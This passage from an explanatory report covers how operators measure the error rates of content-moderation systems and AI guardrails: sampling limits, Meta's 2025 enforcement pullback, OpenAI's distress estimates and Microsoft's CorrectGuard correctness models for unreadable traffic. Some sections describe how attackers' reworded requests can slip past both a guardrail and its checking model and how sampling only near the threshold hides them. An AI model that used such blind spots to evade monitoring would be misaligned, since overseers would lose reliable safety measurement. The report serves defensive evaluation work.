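YouTube recalculates the sample sizes every day from the violation rates of the previous 90 days, so when a group's violation rate rises, it gradually gets more labels. Barnett suggested considering a 30-day average instead, because a 90-day average can be slow to reflect a sudden change.

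### What sampling costs

When harm is very rare, a sample may contain none. If a share *p* of items is harmful, the chance that *n* random items include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. An operator who labels *n* items and finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

3 / *n*

To put an upper limit of 0.01% on the rate, the operator has to label about 30,000 items and find none harmful. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. If one item in the sample is harmful, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.016% for 30,000 labels. Meta often finds too few examples of terrorist propaganda to estimate a rate and publishes only an upper limit.

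For a harm that occurs once in a million requests, even showing that the rate is no higher than that takes 3 million labels and 100,000 hours of work. Random sampling is impractical for harms this rare, so operators have to rely mainly on red-teaming for weapons requests.

Noticing that a guardrail has become much worse takes fewer labels than proving that it is good. In the worked example, labeling a random sample of 30,000 items from the traffic that passed would turn up about 3 misses before the attackers adapt and about 21 afterwards. A sample of 5,000 would turn up 0.5 and 3.5 on average, so labeling that many each week would probably raise suspicion within a week or two.

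An operator can reduce labelling further by concentrating it just below the threshold, where misses are usually most common. Suppose that 10,000 of the 994,105 requests that passed had scores in that band, and that they included 80 of the 100 misses. Labelling 5,000 requests from the band would find about 40 misses. Suppose the attackers then switch to a form that the classifier scores as harmless, and misses rise to 700, of which 620 are far below the band. The same sample would still find about 40, so an operator who labels only requests from the band would report no change.

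Labeling another 5,000 requests spread over the rest of the traffic would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the new misses. Each miss would represent nearly 200 requests, so the estimate would be rough, but it would include the new attacks. Uber's adjudication of cases where its guardrail and judge agree serves the same purpose.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to keep searching for illegal content and very serious violations but to rely more on user reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. Meta turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal.

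This is close to a natural experiment, because Meta deliberately made its filters fire less often and separately measured what people saw.

Meta's enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. In a range of policy areas, Meta acted on less content and its proactive rate fell. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* puts the drop in removals at up to 50%. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, but on Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

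Fewer mistakes cannot explain most of a 50% drop in removals. If 15 of every 100 removals had been wrong, halving the mistakes would eliminate only seven or eight removals, and the other 42 or so that no longer happened would have been correct. Even so, prevalence could stay nearly level if few people saw those posts, or if users reported them before they spread.

It could also stay level because the rules changed. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta had loosened its hate speech policies as well as its enforcement. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so the experiment is more informative about violent content than about hate speech.

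Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March, and the rise in violent content partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) made the second link more directly, stating that violent content had risen again on Facebook "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". By then, mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Later reports gave other explanations for changes in the violent content figure.

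| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

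The latest figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026. Measured violent content on Facebook is now about three times its level before the change. On Instagram, it rose from 0.09–0.10% at the end of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta did not list bullying among the areas with a notable change. Meta now publishes the precision of its removals, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June.

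A site-wide average can hide a large increase for a small group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers. Targeted expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the policy change, and bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900 comments. These counts would also rise if people commented more. Even if weaker enforcement caused the whole increase, tens of thousands of comments would hardly affect an average over all the views on Facebook.

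### When the labels change

Part of the apparent tripling of violent content comes from the way Meta labels its samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes most of that quarter's increases in nudity, violent content and bullying to better reviewer training and new review procedures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed a rise in measured violent content to better training, and a year later Meta said that better measurement had raised the figure for nudity on Instagram although views of it had not increased.

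Small labelling errors matter because violations are rare. Suppose 0.20% of views are violating and each reviewer mislabels 1% of violating items and 1% of non-violating ones. Using one reviewer per item would produce an estimate of about 1.2%, six times too high. Meta may assign two reviewers to a sample and have a third settle any disagreement. If their errors were independent, this would lower the estimate to 0.23%. Real errors are less independent, because reviewers tend to mislabel the same ambiguous posts.

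The published ranges don't include this uncertainty. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* states that YouTube's 95% interval covers sampling error but not the quality of the reviewers. A range can therefore be narrow because the company labelled many views, even if the labels are wrong.

In March, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence from its next reports onwards. The estimated prevalence of nudity on Facebook then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If similar models now help label the sample, any nudity that both the enforcement and labelling models miss would be neither removed nor counted in the estimate. Meta could check for this by having people relabel part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels, and by applying the new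 procedure to samples from before the switch.

The figures also depend on what counts as a violation. When YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, its violative view rate rose slightly because videos it had previously allowed now counted as violations.

An audit can establish whether a company followed its own method, but not whether that method captures the harm. Meta (2022) published an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which found Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly stated according to Meta's criteria. Under those criteria, the bullying figure counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without knowing the context. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) shows why context matters with the example of an insult that is a joke between close friends but abuse from a stranger.

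### OpenAI's estimates of distress

Chatbot companies have published much less data of this kind. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
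| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages of users into numbers of people. Of more than 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

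The choice of unit also makes a large difference here. If the average user sent 30 messages a week, the figures for psychosis and mania would work out to about four such messages per affected user. The two suicide figures can't be compared this way because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect, that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot, and that its estimates might change significantly. It also said it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to find a useful share of the real cases. That suggests the estimates depend on an automated classifier, whereas Meta and YouTube relied on human labels at the time. OpenAI gave no ranges for its estimates and didn't describe how it drew its samples.

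Classifier errors could make the flagged share much higher or lower than the true share. Suppose the system flagged 0.07% of users. If it catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.046% of other users, the true share is 0.03%, or 240,000 of 800 million people. If it catches half the real cases and wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, the true share is 0.12%, or 960,000 people.

These percentages also differ from Meta's prevalence because they count people in distress, including those who got a good answer. To estimate harm, we would need the share of those conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reported only that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. The share of bad responses can't be calculated from these reductions alone, because a 65%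 cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

Judging the answers is difficult too. Clinicians who rated whether responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's automated graders scored the updated model at 91% compliance and the earlier GPT-5 at 77% on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

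OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and new tests based on long simulated conversations, but no new estimates of distress. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These results are good evidence that the newer models are better, but they don't show how many people in distress now use ChatGPT or how often they get bad answers.

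### Published numbers as targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are judged by it. Meta's *Exploring Feedback from Data and Governance Experts* (2019) acknowledged that publishing moderation metrics carries risks. YouTube has described the violative view rate as the primary metric for its company-wide responsibility work, which gives its staff a reason to lower it.

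Companies could lower the rate by removing more harmful videos, which is the purpose of the measure, but it also falls if harmless viewing grows. If total views increase by 25% and views of violating videos stay the same, a rate of 0.20% becomes 0.16%, although people have seen just as much harmful material. Narrower rules would lower the rate too, and a company that broadens its rules, as YouTube did for gambling, reports a higher rate as a result. Nothing in the published reports shows that Meta or YouTube manipulated their rates in these ways.

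A company judged only on prevalence could also improve its figure by removing anything doubtful. Meta now publishes precision as well, which would fall if it did this. A company could raise precision by removing only the most blatant violations, but prevalence would then rise. The two figures are harder to game together than separately, unless the company changes the labels behind both without disclosing it.

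### Conversations nobody else sees

Meta's sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but it leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Excluding private conversations from a chatbot's sample would leave almost nothing to review. To bound a rate at 0.01%, reviewers would have to read 30,000 exchanges, some of them about illness, marriage or suicide, from people who may not expect a stranger to read them. Removing names helps only partly, because the text can still identify someone.

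Outsiders have even less access. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the gap in public knowledge on deliberate secrecy by large technology companies.

Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by writing the conversations themselves. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. That version is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, which means much of the testing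 may have finished too early. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

A parent who gets no alerts cannot tell whether the child is fine or the alert has failed. These tests show that alerts sometimes fail, but not how often they fail for actual teenagers, because the testers chose what to discuss.

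## Microsoft's test of estimating guardrail errors without reading traffic

Many businesses buy AI services on terms that forbid the provider's staff from reading their requests. The provider can still count how often its guardrail triggers, but its staff can't check a random sample of traffic to see whether the guardrail's decisions were right. Researchers at Microsoft have tested whether a second model could do the checking instead.

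### Terms that rule out human review

Under its "zero data retention" terms, OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, apart from images of suspected child abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for misuse across related requests from customers on these terms. When the system finds a likely risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but not the text.

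OpenAI can also move a customer to "Safety Retention" terms, under which staff may read content that a classifier has flagged. Staff could then find false alarms but still couldn't count misses, because requests that no classifier flagged stay unread.

Other providers offer similar limits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" policy with exceptions for particular models. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply to opt out of human review, but warns that opting out may make its abuse detection less accurate. Anthropic, by contrast, requires data logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

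### A second model that checks the first

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose a "correctness model". It receives an input and the guardrail's decision, and estimates

*c* = P(the decision is right, given the input and the decision)

The method doesn't use the guardrail's score or internal activity, so it also suits a rented guardrail that returns only "block" or "allow".

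Faulkner and colleagues took up to 6,000 items from each of 13 public datasets, which covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secret information, and ordinary questions. They ran three open guardrails on every item, used the dataset's label to record whether each decision was right, and trained the correctness models on these records.

To imitate unfamiliar production traffic, the researchers trained on 12 datasets, tested on the thirteenth, and repeated this until each dataset had served as the test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that many public datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. On a 100-point scale of how well they ranked attacks above harmless text, Fomin's detectors scored 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary tests than in tests on a held-out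 dataset. Two of the 13 datasets in CorrectGuard, bipia and bipia_code, appear from their names to be related, so holding out one may not have made it fully unfamiliar.

The researchers tried several kinds of correctness model, including GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt and smaller language models that they trained further for the task. The cheapest was a small neural network that takes an embedding as input, which is a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

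Because an input is either harmful or harmless, predicting whether a known decision is right amounts to classifying the input again. If the correctness model rates an "allow" as wrong, it has in effect classified the request as harmful. It therefore works like a second guardrail and can make some of the same errors as the first.

### Checking a fingerprint instead of the text

Some privacy terms forbid even software from reading the text. Embeddings don't solve this, because software can reconstruct much of the original text from them. For such cases, Faulkner and colleagues used a noisy fingerprint from *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025). Microsoft researchers designed the fingerprint so that separate services could warn each other about attacks without exchanging prompts.

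The software first removes names, account numbers and other personal details, and converts the remaining text into an embedding. It then replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0, and flips some of these bits at random. At the setting used in CorrectGuard, the chance that a bit stays the same is

e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

About 12% of the 3,072 bits therefore flip, or roughly 366. Similar texts still have similar fingerprints. In tests, Gill and colleagues used fingerprints to match attacks to reworded versions with an F1 score of 0.94. But recognising that two texts are alike is easier than judging whether a guardrail classified one of them correctly.

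### The guardrails' own error rates

Before adding a correctness model, Faulkner and colleagues measured how often each guardrail was wrong. The figures are averages over the datasets.

| Guardrail | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 10% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 6% | 49% | 69% |

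These error rates give every dataset equal weight, so 400 harmful requests in one count as much as 6,000 injections in another. They are not production error rates, because real traffic would have a different mix, with far more ordinary requests. The researchers class only one dataset as benign and four as mixed, so the false-alarm rates probably depend on a few datasets.

The miss rates also depend on what the datasets test for. Four of the 13 datasets test for instructions hidden in material such as emails or code, which a guardrail built mainly to catch harmful requests may not recognise. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly in Young's 2025 comparison, compared with 68% in Microsoft's test.

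### How many errors the second model found

An operator without a correctness model has to trust every guardrail decision, so the baseline is the guardrail's accuracy. The table shows how often the best correctness model of each kind correctly predicted whether a decision was right.

| Guardrail | Trusting every decision | GPT-5.4 with examples | Further-trained model | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
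| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 improved on the baseline by 25.8 percentage points for Granite Guardian, the weakest guardrail, but by only 11.2 for Qwen3Guard and 13.6 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. A weak guardrail makes more mistakes for GPT-5.4 to find, and GPT-5.4 is much larger than any of the three guardrails. An operator that could afford to run GPT-5.4 on all traffic might do better to use it as the guardrail.

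For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the best GPT-5.4 version found 62% of the guardrail's errors on average, and 74% of the decisions it marked as wrong were wrong. The fingerprint version found 29% of the errors, and about half of the decisions it marked as wrong were wrong. For Qwen3Guard, it found only 14% of errors and did slightly worse than trusting every decision.

The method also failed on some datasets, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3Guard, the most accurate GPT-5.4 version beat the baseline on only six of the 13 datasets. With Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions beat it on 11, but not on llmail, a collection of injection attacks in emails, or OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary harmless requests. The failure on OpenOrca probably matters more to an operator, because most real traffic is harmless. When a guardrail is already right about nearly all such requests, there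 is little to improve, and every wrong suspicion makes the result worse.

### Keeping the most reliable decisions

An operator could also use a correctness model to rank decisions, accepting those with the highest estimated chance of being right and sending the rest to a slower, stronger check. Faulkner and colleagues found that, with the best correctness model, an operator could accept 37.5% to 52.0% of decisions, depending on the guardrail, before 15% of the accepted decisions were wrong. Without ranking, 33% to 44% of decisions were wrong.

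At a stricter limit of 10%, the best models kept 23.8% to 36.1% of decisions. The fingerprint version kept 14.4% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and less than 2% for the other two. GPT-5.4 was not part of this comparison because it returned a verdict without a probability.

The ranking is clearly informative, but the 15% limit is hard to apply to a live service. The researchers used the true labels to find the point at which 15% of the kept decisions were wrong, and an operator who can't read the traffic doesn't have those labels. The researchers also pooled all 13 datasets, so part of the ranking's success may come from separating easy datasets from hard ones.

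The limit would also be far too loose for a typical service. In the first worked example, the guardrail makes 4,995 false alarms and 100 misses in 1,000,000 requests, so 0.5% of its decisions are wrong. The operator could accept every decision, including the 100 misses, and stay well below the 15% limit.

### Correcting a trigger rate

Adding up the "allow" decisions that the correctness model rates as wrong can greatly overstate the number of misses. Suppose the model judges 99% of decisions correctly, both when the guardrail was right and when it was wrong, which is far better than any model in the paper. In the same worked example, it would flag 99 of the 100 misses, but also about 9,940 of the 994,005 harmless requests that passed. The operator would count about 10,039 misses, about a hundred times the true number.

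That count could still reveal a change. If attackers switched to a new form and misses rose to 700, the count would rise by nearly 600 to about 10,633, while chance alone would move it by about 100. This works only if the correctness model recognises the new form and its error rate on harmless requests stays the same. A wording that gets past the guardrail may well get past the correctness model too.

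The operator could instead use the correctness model to estimate the guardrail's error rates, and put those into the Rogan-Gladen formula. Suppose GPT-OSS-Safeguard checks 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, with the error rates from the benchmark. It catches 510 harmful requests and wrongly flags 5,940 harmless ones, which makes a trigger rate of 6.45%. With the right error rates, the formula returns a prevalence of 1%. But if the correctness model accepts too many false alarms as correct blocks, the operator might put the false-alarm rate at 5% instead of 6%. Even with the right detection rate, the result is then

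*p* = (6.45 − 5) / (51 − 5) = 3.2%

A one-point error has tripled the estimate.

Wrong error rates bias the estimate more when the guardrail is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this bias grows in proportion to 1/*J*, where *J* is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *J* is 0.45 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 0.31 for Granite Guardian, so a one-point error shifts the estimate by about two points for the first and three for the second. When Fiedler applied one language model's error rates to another, the correction in one case made the more accurate model look worse, with apparent confidence. An outdated detection rate can mislead an operator in the same way.

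CorrectGuard's probabilities are not accurate enough for this use. Even for the best pairing, GPT-OSS-Safeguard with a further-trained Phi-4, the model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Some of those differences could cancel out when added together, but an operator would need labels to know. Faulkner and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to rank decisions and set some aside, and warn against treating its probabilities as estimates of production accuracy.

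Recalibrating the probabilities would also require labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to models that grade answers, and takes their error rates from human-labelled examples. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) recommends recalibrating a correctness model after training. When Faulkner and colleagues recalibrated theirs, they could use only the datasets they had trained on, because the held-out dataset represented traffic that nobody may read.

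More unlabelled traffic would not fix this. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assumptions about how the data changed. For example, if requests about network security doubled, the extra requests could come from attackers or from a new customer that trains security staff, and the text alone may not be enough to tell which.

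The formula also fails completely if a check never triggers, because no correction can recover a rate from a count that is always zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automated quality check that reported no failures in 100 test conversations with a food-ordering agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### Sending known inputs through the live guardrail

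Operators can measure a guardrail's error rates without anyone reading customers' text, using the same labelled test inputs that help them detect whether it has been changed or disconnected. If the guardrail flags 600 of 10,000 harmless test inputs, its false-alarm rate on that kind of input is 6%, give or take half a percentage point. Because the inputs are labelled, the operator doesn't need a second model to guess the right answers.

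Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran a similar test from outside. Every week they sent the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 2.4% of them, mostly for violence, including pages about history and police dramas. They also asked language models to repeat the pages, and noticed when GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about abortion. GPT-4.1 refused one page in 75 of 100 further attempts, though it had not refused that page before. An operator should therefore repeat a test before concluding that a guardrail has changed.

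Testing a guardrail on known inputs measures its errors only on those inputs, and customers may write very differently. Correctness models have much the same weakness because they are trained on public datasets, but they do run on real traffic. An operator could reasonably use both, measuring error rates with known inputs and using a correctness model to choose which live decisions get a stronger automated check. Running the correctness model on the known inputs too would show when it had stopped working on familiar material.

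According to *Persona Guardrail*, error rates can come from either examples with known labels or independently adjudicated samples. The operator's own test inputs have known labels, but only an adjudicated sample of live traffic would show how often the guardrail is wrong about what customers write. The customer can usually read its own traffic, so it may be able to label a random sample of requests and send the provider only the number of correct and incorrect guardrail decisions. This would give error rates for live traffic without revealing any text, although a customer that was misusing the service would have a reason to misreport the counts.
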